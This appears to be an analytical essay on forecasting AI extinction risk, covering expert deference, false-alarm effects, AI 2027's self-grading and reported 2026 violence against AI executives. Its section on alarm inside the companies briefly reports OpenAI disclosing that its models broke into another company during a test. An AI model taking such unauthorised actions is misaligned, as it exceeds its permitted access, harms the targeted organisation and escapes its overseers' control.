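A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described an unpublished simulation of a similar problem. People guess a cow's weight one after another, and each announces a mixture of their own estimate and the average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd's average approaches the true weight. If everyone gives half weight to the average so far, the average of 100 guesses is only about as accurate as that of 42 people who guess alone. The hundredth person's guess, however, is typically off by half as much as an unaided one. Deferring makes individual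 guesses more accurate, but it makes the group's average less accurate unless people also announce their original estimates.

If everyone deferred to the consensus, the community would also stop finding mistakes in it, since someone has to pursue ideas that are probably wrong. The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, argues for his own macroeconomic theories but says that anyone made dictator should carry out the consensus policy. Lewis suspects that many people can't keep up this attitude, and that researchers may need some overconfidence to spend years on an unpopular idea.

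Another commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* rarely saw people separate the two numbers outside the effective altruist and rationalist communities. A forecaster can also use the distinction as an excuse, saying 95% on stage and retreating to 40% when challenged, but giving both numbers together prevents this.

### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

People who can't judge the arguments for themselves have to decide whose estimates to trust. After the "death with dignity" post, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel worried that many people were taking Yudkowsky's near-certainty on trust. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He noted that Yudkowsky had never asked people to defer to him.

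Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began designing a programming language for the purpose.

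Three other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing an AI that would then reprogram itself. Garfinkel thinks progress since then has fit Hanson's view better, because it has needed huge amounts of computing power and data. He adds, though, that Hanson had praised a project that now looks like a dead end. He also says that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when his arguments still had important gaps. The third example is Yudkowsky's use of a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave.

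As a sixth example, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never, as far as he knew, publicly taken these mistakes into account.

He called his examples cherry-picked and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would have to correct something. He later said he might drop the example about rational choice from the post. He also accepted that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had hardly tried to weigh these mistakes against Yudkowsky's originality and long study of the subject. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

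That narrower conclusion seems fair. The nanotechnology prediction closely resembles the current one about AI, and Yudkowsky built his early career around it. But a list of selected misses can't show how often his confident predictions come true, because it leaves out his successes. A good record on smaller questions would also be only indirect evidence about extinction forecasts, since no one would be alive to score a correct one.

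Richard Ngo, who had elsewhere warned that AI safety circles were too fond of pessimism, objected strongly to the post. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best thinkers on a very hard subject, and said most other people had cleaner records only because they had never made a bold claim. He also pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he found this more convincing than anything in Garfinkel's list.

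Garfinkel answered that originality and reliability are different. The first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of COVID seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and someone may be early because they were confident before the evidence justified it. The community's shift is also weaker evidence than Ngo suggests if people changed their minds partly because they trusted Yudkowsky, as Garfinkel feared.

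Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but wanted people to correct for this instead of ignoring him. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. Ngo would halve the 90% to 45%, then give that figure 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

That is about twice what everyone else believes, and Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes a decision about funding AI safety research.

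Another participant replied that the differences can be far larger. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic only saves humanity if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% should halve the value they place on that work, but someone at 99.99% should divide it by 10,000. The participant had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and it may not be Yudkowsky's real estimate, but the reasoning holds for anyone who is nearly certain. Ngo is right that people can learn a lot from Yudkowsky's ideas without adopting his numbers, but the numbers still matter to a donor choosing between AI and pandemics.

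Ngo also noticed that checking track records favours people who report only their all-things-considered views. They stay close to the consensus and are rarely badly wrong, while people who supply original ideas look reckless. A bold independent impression that turns out wrong is a smaller failing than a bad bet, which is another reason to label which number is the independent impression and which is the all-things-considered view.

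### Which experts to ask

Lewis's rule is to trust the relevant experts, but it isn't obvious who they are. He imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. For AI, the candidates include the engineers who build the systems, the researchers who study how they might go wrong, and the forecasters with the best general records.

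Selection affects at least the first two groups. People who find the arguments for doom convincing are more likely to become safety researchers, and people who don't are more likely to build AI. Suppose a large class of students studies the arguments, and their estimates of the probability of doom are spread evenly between 0 and 40%. Those above 20% go into safety and the rest become developers. The safety researchers then average 30% and the developers 10%, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk since choosing a career.

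Garfinkel thinks the average risk estimate among people who study AI risk may be too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it. Lewis discusses a similar case in philosophy. Most philosophers of religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't, but believers are also more likely to choose that speciality, so he gives the specialists' view less weight. The same discount has to apply to AI developers, who also have money and reputations at stake. Safety researchers depend on donors who fear AI or on salaries from AI companies, and those interests may bias their forecasts in opposite directions.

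Discounting both groups completely would discard most of what anyone knows about the subject. A partial remedy is to look for people who changed their minds. Garfinkel mentions Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who was publicly fairly dismissive of AI risk, later came to take it seriously, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Because he started out dismissive, his change of mind can't be explained by his having chosen the field out of worry.

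Lewis also suggests using your own judgement to break a question into parts and deferring to experts on each part. Machine-learning researchers may know best how fast the technology is improving, while security specialists know more about whether a hostile system could escape. Political scientists could judge whether governments would react in time. This doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has experience controlling a system smarter than its makers.

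These doubts about the experts make it more reasonable to depart from their median forecast, but not to be nearly certain. If nobody has reliable expertise on superintelligence, the forecaster doesn't have it either.

### What the 2026 code would require

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research. The code mainly addresses claims that a system or method is safe, so applying it to a prediction of doom takes some interpretation.

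The code's requirements increase with the use people make of a claim. Researchers exploring early ideas need only label their conjectures as conjectures, keep a list of uncertainties, and disclose conflicts of interest. An essay in which someone works out why they think extinction is 95% likely would probably fall into this category. The full code applies to claims used to justify deploying a system or to make governance decisions. It would seem to cover someone who gives a senator the same 95% as a reason for a worldwide moratorium.

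That person would have to do much more than state a number and explain it. They would list the assumptions behind the forecast and the ways the argument could fail, and say what evidence would show the forecast was wrong and what should lead policymakers to revise it. They would report how well their earlier forecasts had turned out, including, in Yudkowsky's case, those about nanotechnology. They would name their funders, have independent critics try to refute the argument, and publish the results. They would also spell out what the forecast does and doesn't imply.

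When there is little evidence, Navaie recommends structured expert judgement, in which organisers test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. In the example of the ten forecasters, the weights would be based on test results instead of being equal. But no test question closely resembles human extinction, and experts who predict next year's AI benchmarks well may be no better than others at predicting what superintelligence would do.

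The code would be at least as strict for optimists. Under it, anyone who claims that AI is safe bears the burden of proof, and nobody should dismiss even a seemingly negligible risk without justification. A company that told the same senator the risk was 0.1%, and that he could therefore leave the industry alone, would also have to show its assumptions, interests and forecasting record.

Navaie says the code is still an untested proposal. When he applied it to eight influential alignment papers, every one scored zero for its accounting of uncertainty. In a separate pilot of ten papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim. The samples are tiny and one person did most of the scoring, but the results suggest that the field's formal research doesn't yet meet the standard. It would be unfair to demand the whole code only from people with alarming forecasts. The requirements for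 exploratory work are much lighter, and a forecaster could meet most of them in a paragraph.

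## Whether extreme claims cost credibility

Suppose someone hears two forecasters talk about AI. One says there is a 90% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030, and the other says 10%. She has no idea which of them understands the subject better, so she splits her trust evenly. Then 2030 ends and nothing terrible has happened. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 90%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, her trust in the first should fall to:

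(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

If the two had said 10% and 1%, her trust in the more alarming one would barely move:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

The second pair disagree by a factor of ten, slightly more than the first pair. But both forecasters in the second pair expected nothing to happen, so she learns very little when nothing does. Her trust in the forecaster who says 10% would fall to 10% only after about 23 such dates in a row had passed without the event.

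The false-alarm effect is researchers' term for the loss of trust in a source whose earlier warnings didn't come true. On a simple calculation, it mainly threatens people who are nearly certain and also name a date. Hubinger forecast "more than 10%" within a decade, and he would lose little credibility if the decade passed uneventfully. Williams took a bigger risk by forecasting 70% within three years. Someone who had divided her trust equally between him and a rival who forecast 10% would place only 25% of it in him if nothing had happened by the end of 2029. But he assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so if governments stepped in before then, she would learn little about whether he had been right.

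Real listeners are sometimes more forgiving than the formula implies, because they forget old forecasts or never heard them. Probably few readers of Yudkowsky's TIME article knew that he once expected nanotechnology by 2010 and feared it would wipe out humanity. Listeners can also be harsher. Some will hear "10%" as a prediction that the event will happen, and count the forecast as wrong if a decade passes without it. Others won't distinguish between forecasters, so a person who says 90% may lower their trust in colleagues who said 10%.

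### A forecast that can fail but never succeed

If the catastrophe had happened, the listener's trust in the first forecaster would have risen to 90%. She thought both outcomes equally likely, so the possible gain balanced the possible loss. With a forecast of extinction, she could only ever lower her trust, because she would be dead if it came true. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) make this point about climate change in *Apocalypse now?*, where they write that apocalyptic forecasts have no prior history and that people observe them only when they fail.

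The two researchers gathered 79 forecasts of a climate apocalypse, the earliest from 1970. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon, the predicted dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty. The predicted apocalypse also stayed about two decades away, at an average of 22 years in the 11 forecasts from before 2000 and 21 years in the 68 later ones. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts and non-scientists in fewer than half of theirs, but the forecasts that didn't mention it were easier to find on the web.

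Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failed forecasts can undermine trust in climate science itself, which has many solid results. That may well be true, but they studied only the forecasts and didn't ask anyone whether an expired prediction had changed their mind about the climate.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by not naming a date. As Kraus notes, Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and the passing of any particular year can't refute that. But a sceptic then never gets a clear occasion to reconsider, and she may stop listening after enough uneventful years.

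A warning can also look false because it worked. If engineers warn that a bridge will collapse and the city repairs it, nobody should trust the engineers less when it stays up. Similarly, if campaigners for a pause get one and nothing terrible follows, their opponents will say there was never any danger. The best protection is to state the condition beforehand ("unless the companies slow down"), although a forecaster can abuse this by claiming afterwards that some trivial precaution prevented the disaster.

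Rode advises making small predictions first, so that people have some reason to believe the big one. Fischbeck wants regular forecasts of many different things, with stated uncertainties, so that the public can learn how accurate each forecaster is.

Small predictions help because they can raise trust as well as lower it. Suppose the alarmed forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do a week's programming unaided by a certain date, and his rival gives 20%. If the prediction comes true, the listener's trust in him rises from 50% to 80%. A second such success takes it to 94%. If the date of his 90% catastrophe then passes without one, her trust falls to 64%, still above the 50% she started with.

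Someone could predict AI's abilities perfectly and still be wrong about whether it would turn on its makers. Correct smaller forecasts should raise trust in the forecast of catastrophe only to the extent that the same reasoning supports both. By Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so good behaviour in weaker systems offers little reassurance. If they are right, bad behaviour in weaker systems may not confirm much either. Kraus doubts that the break will be so clean. If it isn't, the behaviour of present systems is evidence about later ones, and forecasters on both sides can gain or lose trust as that evidence accumulates.

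AI companies also make forecasts with specific dates. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. The writer still gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had been more precise and had also predicted what would happen beforehand.

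### What weather warnings show

The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and people soon learn whether each one was right. In the United States, 75% of tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

False tornado alarms may lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares casualties from 1986 to 2004 across American regions with different false-alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, with other measured factors held constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter estimate that a fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4–11%.

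That is a large effect, and it was measured in deaths rather than in what people say about trust. But false alarms weren't assigned to regions at random, so the places that get many of them may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning mattered about equally, so the weather service couldn't expect to save lives just by issuing warnings more or less readily.

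*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports a controlled test of the effect. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid advised most of the students. LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salting, and also showed some students the probability of freezing. The analysis covered 354 students, including a control group that got no advice.

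| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means students acted as they would have without the advice, and a higher score means they followed it.

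Trust rose as false alarms fell, though by less than half a point on a six-point scale, but compliance followed a different pattern. Students whose aid warned least often, missing 11 of the 18 freezing nights, said they trusted it as much as any other group trusted theirs, yet they acted as if they had no aid. So a source that warns too rarely can also lose its influence. This should worry experts who call the danger from AI negligible, because they would lose credibility in the same way after a serious accident.

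LeClerc's other result may be more useful to people with alarming forecasts. Students who saw the probability alongside the advice trusted the forecasts more (2.74 against 2.49), followed the advice more closely and made better decisions. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), also reports that adding a probability improved compliance and decisions, while slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to either. Students who faced 68% false alarms instead of 64% were less likely to follow the advice, an effect the researchers considered moderate, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

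Giving a probability likely helps because someone who reads "30% chance of freezing" doesn't treat a mild night as a mistake. By analogy, people who think there is a 30% chance of disaster from AI will keep more trust if they say "30%" than if they say "AI is going to kill us". But the probabilities the students saw were also accurate. They averaged 29%, and it froze on 18 of the 60 nights, or 30%, which students could see as the game went on. Nobody can check a p(doom) against a similar record of outcomes, so people may trust a precise-sounding number more than they should.

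The evidence is mixed for real hurricane evacuations, where people have more at stake than students with an imaginary budget. LeClerc cites research in which residents who refused to evacuate often mentioned earlier false alarms, but also research finding that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will do so again. In September 2008 officials warned people on the Gulf Coast of "certain death" if they stayed for Hurricane Ike, yet 40% of residents ignored the order to leave. Nobody gave similar residents a milder warning, so we can't tell whether the phrase helped.

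LeClerc also mentions a study of warning systems for car drivers, in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause. If this carries over to AI, a forecaster whose prediction fails should explain why it failed rather than just issue a new date.

### How people react to hearing about extinction

Unlike these weather studies, which follow people through repeated warnings, the experiments on AI mostly test the effect of a single warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments run in 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they differed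 in content but not in tone.

The effects were small. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a drop that narrowly missed significance after correction. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

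Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies, including support for a petition and feelings towards AI, but not trust in the people giving the warning. Participants answered straight away, before any prediction had time to fail. The experiments therefore suggest that people don't dismiss a warning of extinction the first time they read one, but don't show how people would respond after a decade of such warnings.

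Soares's talk at Harvard tested a much blunter message. Kestin and Soares asked the audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. If Soares had discredited his cause by sounding so sure, that share should have fallen. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the survey didn't measure their trust in him.

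Trippenbach and colleagues showed each respondent four messages at a time, drawn from a set of 18, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about existential risk did worst. This ranking is useful for someone building a coalition, but it doesn't show that people disbelieved the extinction messages or thought less of whoever sent them, because a person can believe a warning and still care more about their job. Similarly, the endorsements Soares collected show that respectable people will back a blunt warning, but not whether they would stand by one that failed.

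A direct test would need to run for months. Researchers could give different groups the same short-term prediction about AI, with a probability of 90%, a probability of 10% or no number, wait until the predicted date had passed, and then ask how much each group trusted the forecaster. They should also ask how much each group trusted other AI safety researchers, to find out whether one person's failed forecast lowers trust in the others.

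### AI 2027, a forecast with a date in its title

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027, which has already gone through part of this test. In the scenario, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, but few people use them, while more specialised agents begin to change programming. A fictional company called OpenBrain then concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. During 2027, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence.

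Kokotajlo had earned an audience in roughly the way Rode recommends. In 2021 he wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as a remarkable success. The post did contain errors. For example, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022.

AI 2027 was so detailed that some mistakes were inevitable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is useful to work through specific possibilities even when each one is unlikely. If a story has ten independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. Even very good forecasters will therefore disappoint a reader who expects every detail to come true.

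The title of AI 2027 caused more trouble than its details. By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date had moved to 2028. He still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but that a later date was more likely than not. The group disclosed this in a footnote on the website, and Kokotajlo and Lifland called themselves "highly uncertain" in the launch post. The group considered setting the story a year later but decided that this would take a lot of work and change little. A reader who remembered only the title would reasonably have thought the group was predicting 2027.

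In February 2026 the two main authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimate that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
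| Annualised revenue of 18 billion dollars for the leading company | About 20 billion |
| A valuation of 500 billion dollars by June | 500 billion by October |
| The leading company 3–9 months ahead of the others | 0–2 months ahead |

They were fairly hard on themselves. If they had counted each of their 15 predictions equally, the average pace would have been 75% and the median 84%. They preferred a lower figure than either because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider less important. They also admitted an error in a graph they had shared. The length of coding task that AI can complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace they had meant to show, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph.

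Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo point to a survey whose respondents predicted a score of 88% on the same programming test by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Compared with these forecasts, AI 2027 doesn't look unusually alarmist about 2025.

Self-assessment has limits, because the authors decided what to score and how. They concede that one successful prediction, about the documents companies write to guide their models' behaviour, was already true when they published. A reader complained that they had reported a lead of up to two months without saying which company was ahead. Another low score, for how much AI speeds up AI research, is also hard to interpret. One of the authors explained in a comment on a review at Second Thoughts that it came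 mostly from a change in their estimate of the starting point.

A larger problem is that the predictions for 2025 were the least controversial part of the scenario. A forecaster can be right about revenue and coding agents and still be wrong about superintelligence and its dangers. The grades are good evidence that the group understood how fast AI was moving, but much weaker evidence for the scenario's ending.

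By then the authors had already pushed back their dates. The Guardian reported the change under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (January 2026) complained of substantial errors in this and other articles, including the suggestion that they had ever been confident of reaching a milestone such as superintelligence in 2027. The complaint seems fair because they had published their uncertainty from the start, although they had also put the year in the title of *AI 2027*.

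The headline treated an honest revision as a retreat, and forecasters who expect this have a reason to stay silent when they change their minds. Staying silent would be a mistake if listeners judge them by their latest figure. If the forecaster in the opening example lowered his estimate from 90% to 30% well before the date, and the date then passed without the event, the listener's trust in him would be 44% instead of 10%.

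Later revisions have gone the other way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) put the pace of progress at about 70–90% of what AI 2027 had predicted, up from 65% in February. The three also said that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown wouldn't refute them. The AI Futures Project blog records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The January headlines evidently hadn't stopped Congress from hearing him, though one appearance doesn't show what the public thinks of him.

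Trippenbach and colleagues expect the public to dismiss the scenario because people underestimate exponential growth, but they didn't test anyone who had read it.

### Alarm inside the companies in 2026

Between July and September 2026, more of the people who build AI, such as Hubinger and Williams, joined those sounding the alarm. People who favour plain speech could take this as support for their view. Yudkowsky and others had been warning for two decades, and if such warnings reduced trust, the experts closest to the technology should by then have been the least willing to repeat them.

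The warnings had been going on for years, but this wave of concern came within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into another company during a test. That timing suggests that events prompted the concern more than the warnings did. An engineer who saw that happen could worry about it without trusting Yudkowsky. New capabilities matter too, since a forecast that sounded absurd when AI could barely write a paragraph sounds less absurd once it can do much of a programmer's job. The earlier warnings could still have helped people understand the incidents, or made the subject respectable enough to discuss. Showing that would require comparing people who had heard the warnings with similar people who hadn't.

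Some of the change may also be in what people say publicly rather than what they believe. Kestin and Soares mention that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey had doubled to 10% by December 2024, a year and a half before the incidents. Employees who already put the risk at 10% may have decided that the summer of 2026 was a good time to say so. That would fit Leahy and Alfour's claim that many insiders were holding back, and it would mean the incidents changed fewer minds than the headlines suggest.

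Company employees are also a poor test of the false-alarm effect. They can judge the systems for themselves, so they need to rely less on anyone's reputation. The effect should be strongest among people who can't check, such as voters and most politicians. A change of opinion inside Anthropic doesn't show how much those people trust the forecasters.

Even if the incidents vindicated the earlier warnings, they vindicated some more than others. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster with a p(doom) of 95% would have put the chance of an AI breaking into another company by 2026 at 90%, a second forecaster with a p(doom) of 10% would have put it at 70%, and a sceptic would have put it at 10%. A listener who had split her trust evenly between the first forecaster and the sceptic should now put 90% of it in the forecaster. But if she had split it evenly between the two forecasters, her trust in the first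 should rise only from 50% to 56%, because the second had also thought such a break-in likely.

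## Whether warnings of extinction cause violence

A failed forecast mostly hurts the forecaster. Critics of the AI safety community think its warnings also endanger other people, because someone who believes them may attack people building AI. This could happen even though the forecast doesn't logically justify violence, since frightened people often reason badly.

Very few violent incidents have any known connection with fear of AI, and some of those don't seem to have been about extinction.

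### Cases before the attack on Altman's home

The deadliest case involves the Zizians, a cult-like group that Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, links to six deaths. By her account, the group's leader became an "ultraradical" within the rationalist community, the online circle around LessWrong, then came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. Abrams adds that the leader doesn't represent that community. Even if Abrams is right about the leader's beliefs, fear of AI doesn't explain why the dead include a landlord in California and a US Border Patrol agent, neither of whom was building AI.

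In November 2025, people feared that a co-founder of Stop AI, a protest group that wants AI development halted, might become violent. Such fears are worth taking seriously, but they shouldn't be counted as attacks.

In early April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre project, and left a note reading "no data centres". *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*, an AFP article in The Straits Times, dates the attack to 6 April, though accounts differ on the day. People oppose data centres for many reasons, including electricity prices and noise, and the note as reported doesn't mention extinction. The attack suggests that disputes about AI can turn violent even when forecasts of extinction play no part.

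### The firebomb and the prosecution

Critics most often cite the firebombing of Altman's home on 10 April 2026. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, is accused of the attack and has pleaded not guilty to the state charges.

Prosecutors say he came to San Francisco to kill Altman. They claim he brought a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets, and acquired several containers of kerosene, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges*. They say he lit and threw the firebomb at about 3:30 a.m. and less than an hour later was at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, telling security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene.

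Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports details from records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. Moreno-Gama checked into a hotel in the city on 6 April, spent the night of the 8th in Redding, in northern California, and returned to the same hotel on the 9th. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. Police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him, and suspected she might have helped him. That call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, and the authorities hadn't explained the trip to Redding.

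He faces charges in state and federal court. The state charges include the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, and carry between 19 years and life in prison. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) lists two federal charges: damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The "firearm" is apparently the firebomb, because The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco* describes that charge as possession of an unregistered destructive device. In May officials still hadn't said whether Altman was home during the attack.

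The two sides disagree most about Moreno-Gama's state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" and blamed an acute mental health crisis. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the attack was very clearly targeted and that she had no evidence of a mental health issue (ABC News, 2026). Ward later told the court that Moreno-Gama had been seeing a psychiatrist since February 2026 and had more than one diagnosis. A prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and Ward replied that she had handed over what she intended to use, according to Courthouse News.

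By July the defence was saying he had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the accused gets treatment. Ward said she wasn't asking for diversion at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

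### What he reportedly wrote and whom he contacted

Critics blame forecasts of extinction mainly because of a document Moreno-Gama was allegedly carrying. According to court filings, it discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman and other AI executives. It also contained executives' names and addresses. The document reportedly urged others to continue his "work", and said that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example" to prove he was sincere.

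He had some contact with the organised movement. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), which carries an AP report, quotes PauseAI as saying that he had no role in the group but had joined its forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there, on average fewer than three every two months if he posted throughout that time. PauseAI said that none of them explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

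His contact with Stop AI seems to have been briefer. Valerie Sizemore, a co-founder, told AFP that he asked on the group's server whether he could discuss violence against the founders of AI companies. She said the moderators told him that posting about it would get him banned, and he never came back. Stop AI has an interest in showing that it turned him away, but her account suggests that he was already thinking about violence when he asked.

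Before the attack he also said in an interview for the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human race. His lawyer describes him as a kind person who had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger. That description and the prosecution's evidence could both be accurate if his thinking changed in the months before the attack.

### The gunfire two days later and Altman's response

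Early on Sunday 12 April, somebody in a moving car fired a shot near Altman's home, and the San Francisco Standard reported that the house appeared to have been attacked a second time. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded at the time. It therefore probably doesn't belong on lists of attacks on AI executives.

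Altman had answered the firebombing with a blog post and a photograph of his husband and young son, which he hoped would discourage attacks on his home. He wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" and mentioned an "incendiary" article about him, which commentators took to be a critical profile in The New Yorker. He called much of the criticism of his industry sincere and the fear of AI justified, but asked both sides to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and to try to have fewer explosions in fewer homes.

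He later said he regretted his choice of words about the article. Mowshowitz, who considered the profile fair and accurate, thought it unlikely to have prompted the attack. The profile came out earlier in the same week as the attack, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026), and hotel records show that the suspect had already travelled from Texas and checked in by Monday of that week. If prosecutors are right that he came to kill Altman, he had probably decided to do so before he could have read the profile. Mowshowitz guessed that anxiety about Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, had provoked somebody who was already close to violence, though he had no direct evidence for this either.

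Altman's request to de-escalate the rhetoric was reasonable, but he didn't specify which rhetoric he meant. Mowshowitz worried that such requests easily become calls to stop mentioning the worst risks. A critic could comply with Altman's request by dropping personal abuse while still saying that OpenAI's work may kill everyone.

### How a warning might lead to an attack

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher whose newsletter *AI Panic* covers hostility towards AI, told AFP that talk of existential risk had radicalised the suspect rather than worries about jobs or the environment. She wants a broader discussion of how such talk "radicalizes the most vulnerable individuals". Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump administration, wrote that the rhetoric of those who want to pause or stop AI was out of control, and that its potential to cause violence no longer seemed hypothetical.

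Abrams gives the fullest explanation of how this might work. She argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk, so they become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. They may also decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She says the Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality and recruit followers, and that white supremacists have attacked people and infrastructure hoping to speed up society's collapse.

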